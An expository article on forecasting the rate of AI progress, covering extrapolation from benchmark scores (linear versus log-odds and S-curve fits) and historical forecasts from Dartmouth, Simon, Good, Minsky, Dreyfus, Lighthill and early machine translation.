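# Projecting the rate of progress in artificial intelligence from how current methods fare on its hardest open problems

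## How a hard problem becomes a forecast

Since artificial intelligence research began in the 1950s, researchers and onlookers have tried to predict how fast the field will advance, and one approach has stayed in use throughout. The forecaster picks a hard open problem, meaning a task that researchers of the time regard as central to intelligence and that no existing system does well. The forecaster then projects the field's progress from how current methods fare on that problem.

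The arithmetic is the same as for a journey. One estimates how much of the problem is left and how much of it current methods get through in a year, and divides:

years left = distance left ÷ speed

Carrying an observed rate forward like this is extrapolation. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) describe it as the most widely used statistical forecasting technique, and they distinguish statistical techniques from those based on human judgement, such as surveys. In practice, people mix the two. For example, someone sees a demonstration, forms an impression of how fast the field is moving and how far it has to go, and forecasts "twenty years" without writing down a number for either.

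The inference has three versions. In the first, a program does something impressive on a small or simplified case, and the forecaster concludes that the rest is near. In the second, current methods have failed for years, so progress looks close to zero, and the forecaster concludes either that the goal is far off or that it needs a new idea. Concluding that it needs a new idea gives no date, since someone might have the idea next year. In the third, the forecaster fits a curve to a series of scores and reads off the date at which the curve reaches some chosen level.

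Curve-fitting has at least one famous success. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the trend, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as an exception and suggest that it worked because chess has an accepted scale for human performance. Most forecasts have been about machine intelligence in general, which has no such scale.

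### Methods and benchmarks

Until the 1990s, most AI was symbolic AI, which uses hand-written rules and searches over explicit symbols, each standing for an object or idea. Deep learning has dominated since about 2012. Instead of writing rules, engineers train a neural network, which consists of many layers of adjustable numbers, on large amounts of data until it produces the right outputs.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then adapted to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers can improve it by scaling, which means increasing its size, its data or the computing power they use. A reasoning model is a language model trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so that it works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, as a preview in September 2024.

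To compare systems over time, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark is called saturated when the leading systems all score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%. MMLU, a set of about 16,000 exam-style questions, came close to saturation in four years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, while human experts score about 90%. The 2024 score is nearly human-level only in the sense that it is close to what experts score on exam questions.

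### Why some problems seemed hardest

Common sense, language and perception gained a reputation as the hardest problems in AI, although small children cope with all of them. They were hard for symbolic AI because people do these things without knowing how. Anyone who reads "She left the ice cream on the radiator and came back to a puddle" knows at once what the puddle is. A program that runs on hand-written rules needs a fact about radiators and another about melting, and its programmer cannot list in advance which facts it will need for the next sentence. Perception is similar. People easily recognize a chair seen from behind, in poor light, with a coat over it, but nobody can write down the rule for doing so, whereas the rules of chess fit on a page.

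Researchers went further and called such problems "AI-complete". Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He argues that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, because nearly all human knowledge can be put into words and understanding words takes encyclopedic knowledge. He makes similar arguments for vision, learning, reasoning and robotics. *AI-complete*, an entry in the Jargon File (a glossary of programmers' slang), traces the term to "NP-complete", a label for computing problems where a fast method for any one would yield a fast method for all.

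The analogy with NP-completeness is loose, because mathematicians have proved that NP-complete problems convert into one another, but nobody has proved this for vision and language. Shapiro claims only that vision requires general intelligence if one defines "interpreting" an image broadly enough. A program that names the objects in a photograph solves a narrower problem without solving the others. An AI-complete problem would be ideal for forecasting, because predicting when it will be solved would also predict when the rest of AI will be. But the equivalence covers only complete solutions, so it gives no reason to think that being halfway to solving language means being halfway to solving AI.

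Any list of hard problems is also subject to a selection effect. Shapiro notes that people stop counting a task as AI once a program can do it. The first program to solve calculus integrals at the level of a first-year student was an AI project, but many people do not regard its far stronger commercial successors as AI. So the list at any date consists of whatever current methods cannot yet do, and a person who judges the field by it will tend to see failure.

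### Five assumptions

Getting from a hard problem to a date takes up to five assumptions. The examples in the table are invented.

| Assumption | What the forecaster takes for granted | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The chosen score rises in step with real progress. | A reading score jumps 30 points because the test questions leaked into the training data. |
| Inputs | Computing power, money and researchers go on growing as they did in the observed period. | A laboratory doubled its budget every year while scores climbed, and next year the budget stays flat. |
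| Methods | Future methods will improve at the rate of those observed, with no break for better or worse. | Speech recognition gains two points a year for a decade, then a new technique adds fifteen at once. |
| Transfer | Success or failure on the chosen problem carries over to other problems. | A program wins at bridge, and its makers expect it to negotiate contracts soon. |
| Distance | The forecaster knows how much of the problem remains. | A team thinks its translator is 80% finished, and the last 20% takes most of the work. |

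The distance assumption gives the numerator of the fraction, and the inputs and methods assumptions keep the denominator constant. If the measure assumption fails, neither number means much. The transfer assumption applies afterwards, when someone extends the forecast from the chosen problem to AI as a whole.

Leaked questions are a documented problem. Sarma and colleagues also point to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Developers who want a high score can optimise for the test without improving the underlying skill.

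*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much the inputs assumption matters. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The paper estimates that if training compute (the computing power used for training) were held constant, better algorithms alone would yield about 0.3 units a year, within a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, progress would slow by nearly half if compute stopped growing, but the range allows for anything from a barely noticeable slowdown to a severe one.

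In the same work, Ho and colleagues test the methods assumption by fitting a line to the best models up to September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The projection was slightly too low, and every model that set a new high after the cutoff was a reasoning model. They had deliberately chosen the worst available cutoff, just as reasoning models arrived, so the small miss is fairly encouraging for extrapolation over one year, but less so over ten.

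In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) see more danger in extending the trend. They model overall capability as the product of separate technologies, each of which improves rapidly and then levels out. In their account, gains from ordinary training were levelling out when reasoning began to drive progress. The product looks like one smooth exponential as long as each new technology arrives in time, so anyone who extends that exponential is also forecasting, perhaps without noticing, that breakthroughs will continue.

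The transfer assumption has drawn the most philosophical criticism. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, presents the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's argument that progress in one domain should not be treated as progress toward general intelligence. Treating it that way is close to what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, and she says it wrongly assumes a continuity between a chess-playing computer's intelligence and a person's. Separately, she rejected the belief that chess should be harder for AI than common sense, because computers could beat grandmasters but still lost to young children at common-sense tasks. Success at chess had not brought success at common sense. Pessimists cannot assume transfer either, since failure at one task need not mean failure at the next.

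That leaves the distance to a solution, which is hard to estimate because nobody knows the size of an unsolved problem until someone has solved it. Some surveys ask researchers what fraction of the way their field has come. A benchmark score seems firmer because it is a percentage, but it does not by itself show how much of the problem remains.

### Two scores, two dates

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 6% in two years. A straight line through the two scores climbs 2 points a year, so it would take another 42 years to climb the remaining 84 points to 90%.

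The same scores can also be expressed as odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If p is the share of questions a system answers correctly, the odds are p/(1−p). They were 2 to 98 and are now 6 to 94, so they have roughly tripled. A forecaster who expects them to keep tripling every two years can use their logarithm, ln(p/(1−p)), called the log-odds, which rises in a straight line when the odds multiply at a steady rate. The log-odds rose from −3.89 to −2.75, or 0.57 a year. At 90% they are +2.20, which is 4.95 higher than today. Dividing 4.95 by 0.57 gives about 8.7, so the forecast is now about 9 years.

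The two forecasts diverge quickly. After two more years, the straight line reaches 10% and the log-odds line reaches 17%. After four, they reach 14% and 38%.

Why would anyone prefer the log-odds? Because benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve. A benchmark contains questions of varying difficulty. While systems are too weak for nearly all of them, even large improvements hardly move the score. Then systems reach the level at which most of the questions lie, and the score climbs fast. Near the top only the hardest questions remain, and it flattens again. Ho and colleagues write this as

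ln(p/(1−p)) = α(C − D)

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a number that depends on how widely the difficulty of its questions is spread. If C rises by the same amount every year, the log-odds rise in a straight line and the score itself traces an S.

They chose that formula for simplicity, so their results are not independent proof of it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares curve shapes directly, using the best scores from 2020 to 2025 and a statistic that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, an S-curve fits clearly better than a straight line (16.7 against 29.6). On MMLU, with seven data points, the S-curve fits only slightly better (25.9 against 27.0).

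Other support comes from scaling. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the score a model can attain after full training is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of its initial training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses a similar relation, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) builds an S-curve into its forecasting method. For scores to follow such a curve over time, compute must multiply by a steady factor each year. It has grown four to six times a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, but the log-odds forecast relies on the inputs assumption for that growth to continue.

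The choice between the two lines matters most at low scores. The bottom of an S-curve is almost flat, so a straight line fitted there projects decades of slow progress and reaches high scores later than the log-odds line. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so the two forecasts differ less, and the straight line gets there first. If the score had gone from 40% to 50% in two years, the straight line would reach 90% in 8 more years and the log-odds line in about 11.

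Nine years is still not a safe answer. On a benchmark of 100 questions, one more correct answer on the first test would have made the starting score 3% and the log-odds forecast about 14 years, while one fewer would have made the score 1% and the forecast about 5 years. Multiple-choice tests with four options add another difficulty, because guessing alone earns 25%. Errors in the answer key can also keep the top score below 100%. With a ceiling of 92%, the forecast becomes eleven years, and with a ceiling of 60%, the score never reaches 90%. Curves with any of these ceilings pass exactly through 2% and 6%, so we can't tell from those two scores which ceiling is right.

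*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general weakness of S-curves. Early data are enough to estimate the initial growth rate but contain very little information about the ceiling or the inflection point, where growth begins to slow. Forecasts tend to be poor until the data run past that point. Benchmarks have an advantage over epidemics and oil production, two of the paper's examples, because their ceiling is usually known to lie near 100%.

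Forecasting is harder when a measure has no ceiling. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and projected that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at June 2025, which would mean progress could plausibly plateau soon. But the newest model in their data dated from November 2025, only five months later, and Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to incomplete data typically place the inflection close to the present. Ge and colleagues offer their curve mainly to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they acknowledge that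 the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

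## The first AI programs and the forecasts built on them, 1956–1973

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months of 1956 studying the subject at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They hoped to get machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on one or more such problems in a single summer. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and small for many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that people could not yet write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

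Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call this forecast wildly inaccurate, but think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. In *AI prediction case study 1*, an earlier version of the same analysis, they reconstruct the likely reasoning behind it. The organisers were used to building simple models of complicated problems and extending them until they worked. Computers could already do mathematics that had required skilled people, and nobody had good reason to think an English sentence would be harder. A sceptic in 1955 could have replied that formal methods had solved only the easiest problems, but this too would have been only a suspicion.

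### What the programs did

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise that derives mathematics from logic. The program used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which steps to try. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that it proved 38 of 52 theorems. Their next program was the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). It repeatedly compared the current state of a problem with the goal and chose an operation that would reduce the difference. It could solve the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

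Arthur Samuel's checkers program searched a tree of possible moves, scored the positions at the ends of the branches and adjusted its scoring with experience. It beat a former Connecticut champion. Around 1970, researchers at MIT built programs for a "blocks world", a tabletop holding a few simple solids. Terry Winograd's program moved simulated blocks in response to typed English instructions and answered questions about what it had done.

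In each case a person had already turned the problem into something a computer could search. Researchers gave the General Problem Solver the missionaries puzzle as a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted moves. Winograd's program could follow a conversation partly because the conversation was limited to blocks.

The researchers who wrote these programs had reasons to expect the same methods to work on harder problems. Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace part of their confidence to 1955, when Newell and Simon concluded that strings of bits in a computer could stand for features of the real world as well as numbers. If symbols could represent anything, a program that manipulated them well might reason about anything. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon also aimed to explain how people solve problems, so they counted a working program as evidence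 about the mind.

Chess mattered for the same reason. According to a 1983 history, the founders believed that a few great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour and that researchers could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else. Whoever got to the essence of great chess would, in their view, have reached the core of human thought. This is an unusually strong form of the transfer assumption, because it takes one game to represent all intelligent behaviour. The history is quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

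### The forecasts in their own words

Simon gave the best-known forecast at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), credits both men with the content. He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date for this.

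A year later, Newell, Shaw and Simon explained the reasoning behind the forecasts. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, they say that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach the problem-solving power needed for the theorem and the music. They based this on their experience with logic and chess. They had a few programs and an impression of how much work was left, but no series of scores to extrapolate from.

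I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, and Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, looked further ahead. Muehlhauser gives the original wording of their forecasts, which come to this:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if it comes within a century | 1972–1989 |
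| Minsky | 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | Minsky, then 33, died in 2016 |
| Good | 1962 | An explosive development of science by machines that design better machines | 1978 |
| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not within the century | By 2000 |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence "substantially solved" within a generation | Roughly the 1990s |
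| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984–2004 |

Good's estimates show the distance assumption failing. In 1959 he put his goal 20 years away, and in 1970, 24 years away. He had changed the wording of the goal, but eleven years of research had apparently not brought it closer. In 1962 he had reasoned that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. He had no way to check these ratios.

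In his 1967 forecast, Minsky listed what machines had begun to do: play games, learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems and deal with "ordinary-language expressions". Machines could do all of these things, though some only in a rudimentary way. He inferred that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, in effect treating the compartments as roughly equal in difficulty.

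In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face service. It is therefore doubtful that Simon meant a machine with general human intelligence. But he distinguished what machines could do technically from what it would be economical to have them do, and his technical claim is strong even in context.

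The other quotation is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with the reporter, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also claimed that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could explore the moon for months without guidance from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

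Most researchers published no forecast, so optimists are over-represented among the quotations. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later still (figures rounded). The survey did not measure how confident they were. Nearly three-quarters therefore put the goal beyond 1992, about when Minsky's "generation" would end. The 27% were wrong, and by 2022, the end of the second group's range, there was still no machine that most researchers would have called the equal of an adult across the full range of abilities.

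### Dreyfus's objection

The RAND Corporation, where Newell worked, hired Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate its AI programme (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus began his 1965 report by reviewing the field's record in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each area he found early success on easy tasks, or poor results on hard ones, followed by diminishing returns.

Dreyfus's main example was chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal but weak chess on a reduced board of six squares by six. By 1965, he wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played badly on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In geometry, a reviewer praised Herbert Gelernter's program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. The proof showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle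 are equal, and Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, in about 300 AD. Gelernter predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not.

Dreyfus argued that the stall meant more than that the next stage of the work was harder. As evidence, he compared the programs with transcripts of people thinking aloud and identified three things people do that the programs did not.

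Dreyfus called the first "fringe consciousness". In one transcript, a chess player notices that a rook is undefended, and only then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out", and the programs did the same thing. Noticing the rook draws on the whole board at once, and the transcript shows no sign that the player checked the pieces one by one.

People can also distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is incidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had given one of their programs a planning method that depended on sorting twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential. But they did the sorting themselves before the program ran, and Dreyfus thought this was the part that took insight.

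The third is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. People interpret the phrase only as precisely as the occasion requires, whereas a program needed every meaning fixed in advance.

Dreyfus thought researchers expected to succeed because they assumed that all thinking consists of discrete, definite operations. He found no independent evidence for this assumption, since the evidence they offered was the programs themselves. He accepted that the brain obeys physics and that a digital computer could therefore simulate it in principle, as it could any physical process, but he answered that nobody knew the brain's equations and that solving even the simplest would take too long.

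He then divided intelligent activity into four areas:

- simple association, such as learning nonsense syllables;
- everyday activity without strict rules, such as using language or recognising a face;
- formal problems small enough to calculate through, such as checkers and elementary logic;
- formal problems too large for that, such as chess.

Programs had succeeded in the first and third areas. Researchers took those successes as progress along a single scale toward human intelligence, but Dreyfus held that the areas were discontinuous. If any movement toward the goal counts as progress, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. This error is known as the first-step fallacy, which a 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, defines as assuming that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine.

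Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but concluded that the 1965 arguments were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Symbolic programs struggled with context, ambiguity and perception for decades. But Dreyfus claimed too much when he extended his argument from the methods of 1965 to digital computers in general. He wrote that everyday activity was "totally intractable" for them, that the boundary of what they could do might be near, and that nothing could be done "directly toward building machines which will be intelligent" until some non-digital device was available. *AI prediction case study 2* cites as counterexamples the digital machines that had since beaten every human at chess, produced understandable translations and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Digital systems trained on data now do much of what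 he placed in his second area.

Seymour Papert of MIT had objected at the time, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think none could exist. That is a fair criticism of Dreyfus's overreach, but it is weaker against the narrower point that no existing algorithm could do the task and that success at checkers was no evidence that one soon would.

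Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth organisers, had expressed a similar doubt more carefully in 1961. At a panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, he agreed that a computer can carry out any process that can be described exactly, but said that nobody could describe the brain that way. Computers, he said, performed one small operation at a time and could fail because of a single bad connection, whereas the brain worked on many things at once and survived a good deal of damage. He suggested that efficient machines for pattern recognition or translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today", one in which no single component had a simple, describable function. Neural networks fit that description quite well, except that they are programs on digital machines. This exception is a weaker objection to Shannon's view than to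 Dreyfus's, because Shannon spoke only of what would be efficient.

Two years later Shannon explained why he distrusted forecasts, including his own. He thought people underestimate progress because they extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. He added that they cannot foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains but miss the aeroplane.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

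In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, assessed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that its disappointments shared a cause, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. Suppose a robot must choose one of 10 actions at each step, and its program can check 1,000 complete plans a second. The right-hand columns assume a heuristic that rules out all but 3 actions at each step.

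| Steps in the plan | Plans with 10 actions | Time to check them | Plans with 3 actions | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 second | 27 | under 1 second |
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes | 729 | under 1 second |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32 years | 531,441 | 9 minutes |
| 24 | 10²⁴ | 32 trillion years | 282 billion | 9 years |

Success on a three-step task is very little evidence that a program can handle a twelve-step one. Faster hardware doesn't help much, since with ten possible actions at each step, a computer 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further. The heuristic helps a great deal, but someone has to know which seven actions to discard, and a wrong choice can eliminate the only plan that works. Lighthill concluded that programs did well where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and that this gave little hope for general-purpose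 programs.

McCarthy correctly replied that AI researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning. The Dartmouth proposal had already dismissed trying every possible answer as inefficient. He also complained that Lighthill had divided the field into practical automation, the study of the brain and building robots to connect the two, which left out its main scientific work, studying problem solving in its own right.

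McCarthy's reply is a better defense of the research than of the forecasts, which required heuristics that could keep pace with the combinatorial explosion, not just knowledge that it existed. Newell's own work supports this reading. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) records that after the first programs he concentrated increasingly on the limitations that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's laboratory in 1974 and found it booming, recalled that when he joined a few years later the simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that". But Lighthill's argument applies only to methods that enumerate possibilities, and it cannot be used to predict when someone will find a method that avoids enumeration.

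The British government used James Lighthill's report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding for AI fell at about the same time. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had already issued an unfavorable report on machine translation in 1966.

### How chess fell

Simon's deadline passed in 1967. The strongest programs of 1968 still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *simon-newell-1958*, an online entry on the forecast. One chess player had a better idea than the forecasters of how far chess programs had to go. In a memoir reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalled that he had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed because he "knew too much about chess".

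The forecast came true in May 1997, forty years after the talk, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It won largely by counting out possible moves and replies. Purpose-built chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second, and it rated them with a scoring formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move.

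Chess has the same combinatorial explosion as Lighthill's robots, with about 35 legal moves in a typical position. But a program can safely skip any line that a competent opponent would never allow, which at best cuts the growth from a factor of 35 per turn to about 6. A machine 1,000 times faster can then look roughly four turns further ahead. A few extra turns make a chess program markedly stronger, so decades of faster hardware led to a championship. The Dartmouth group had said that machine capacity was not the major obstacle, but in chess it was a large part of the obstacle. Dreyfus had been too pessimistic, because he expected the explosion to stop any program that could not "zero in" as people do.

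The founders had valued chess for the principles they expected it to reveal, but Deep Blue won without revealing them. Its method needs a complete list of legal moves, a board that shows everything relevant and a formula for telling good positions from bad. None of these exists for a conversation or for work in a kitchen. Russell and Norvig had correctly predicted the 1997 win from the trend in chess ratings, but that trend gave a date only for chess.

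## Machine translation, 1954 to the present

Translation was one of the first hard open problems that people tried to solve with a computer. In 1954 the organisers of a demonstration thought useful machine translation might be three to five years away. In 1960 one of the field's pioneers argued that no program would match a qualified human translator in the foreseeable future. Both of these opposite projections were about programs that used a dictionary and hand-written rules.

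### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian keyed in Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations within seconds. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The story made the front pages. IBM and Georgetown University had developed the program together. It had a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings and just six rules, according to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

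The rules worked on codes attached to the dictionary entries. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program chose by the ending, so that *ugla* gave "angle" and *uglya* gave "coal". Another rule changed the word order. Russian puts "general" before "major", so the entry for "major" carried a code that made the program check the previous word for a matching code. If it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

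Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He acknowledged that nobody could yet put in a Russian book at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. But he also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or one rule for every 200 words. The demonstration had used one for every 42 dictionary entries. Each rule would have to cover nearly five times as many words, in a much larger and messier vocabulary, and nothing in the demonstration suggested that it could.

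Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin had chosen the sentences. Hutchins lists 65 of them, and many differ only in their nouns: people prepare TNT out of coal, ammonite out of saltpeter, alcohol out of potatoes. None were questions or contained negatives or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The program checked only adjacent words and never chose between more than two English equivalents. Hutchins thinks a bigger dictionary would have let it translate other chemistry sentences with the same patterns. It could translate the sentences on general subjects, which the newspapers liked best, because the team had written dictionary entries to suit them.

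A program will score close to 100% on sentences its makers picked to suit it, no matter how much of the language it cannot handle. On ordinary text, if a program translates 95% of words correctly and its errors fall at random, it gets a whole 20-word sentence right only 36% of the time. To learn how far they had to go, the Georgetown team would have needed to test their program on sentences they had not chosen.

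The demonstration attracted money from the Central Intelligence Agency, which, through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The enlarged team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it.

### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, took up the first research post in machine translation, at MIT in 1951, and convened the field's first conference a year later. In 1954 he wrote in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* that translating a novel well takes imagination and some creative ability. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up on literature but still had hopes for technical prose. By 1960 he had given up on technical prose too, at least for a machine expected to match a qualified translator without human help.

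*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases its argument on a short passage from a children's story, in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Most languages use different words for these, so a translator has to choose.

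A dictionary lists both meanings of "pen", and grammar cannot distinguish them because both are nouns that fit after "in the". Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum set off much of the early research, had argued that enough words on either side would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for an intelligent reader, who knows that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen, even though the story never mentions sizes.

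His second example was aimed at programs that choose a word's meaning from the words near it. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the word "inkstand" correctly suggests a writing pen. "The inkstand was in the pen" contains exactly the same words, so such a program would again choose a writing pen, which is wrong here.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why researchers could not simply give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought so fanciful that it hardly deserved discussion. People, he argued, know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

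He admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, though he expected few in scientific papers. But if they occur even occasionally, a human editor is still needed to catch the machine's mistakes. He wanted researchers to accept this and work out the best division of labour between human and machine.

Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success had misled his colleagues. Suppose the dictionary meanings of the words in a 20-word Russian sentence allow tens of thousands of renderings. A program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, so 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. It has eliminated more than 99% of them, but anyone choosing at random among the rest would be right one time in 81. He called this a case of the "80% fallacy". He thought the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent could not be done with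 any amount of effort.

### What the ALPAC committee measured

By 1964 the American government had spent about ten years and $20 million on machine translation and related work. The agencies paying for it asked for an independent review, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compares the translation routes then open to the government:

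| Route | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine, with people editing the output | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | no figure |
| Air Force contractors | $33 | usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service, which used freelancers | $16 | 50 pages in 15 days |

The last price is per 1,000 English words, and the others are per 1,000 Russian words. English translations tend to be longer than the Russian originals, so the real gap was somewhat smaller, but the freelancers were still much cheaper.

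The committee also cited a study of how well people could read machine translations. Readers of unedited machine output in physics were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing reduced the loss in comprehension to 13%. Editing hardly helped in the earth sciences, where comprehension was 25% lower without it and 23% lower with it.

ALPAC printed recent output from four systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. One gave "onion/bow" in a list of plants, because Russian *luk* means both. Another translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and a third translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee printed some of the sentences from 1954 below these, and they were more readable than anything produced ten years later. Readability had fallen because the systems had moved from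 chosen sentences to an ordinary article, not because the field had gone backwards.

The programs also made these mistakes on sentences much easier than the ones Bar-Hillel considered impossible for a machine to translate. "Wheat" and "peas" are next to *luk*, so the neighbouring words alone would have settled its meaning.

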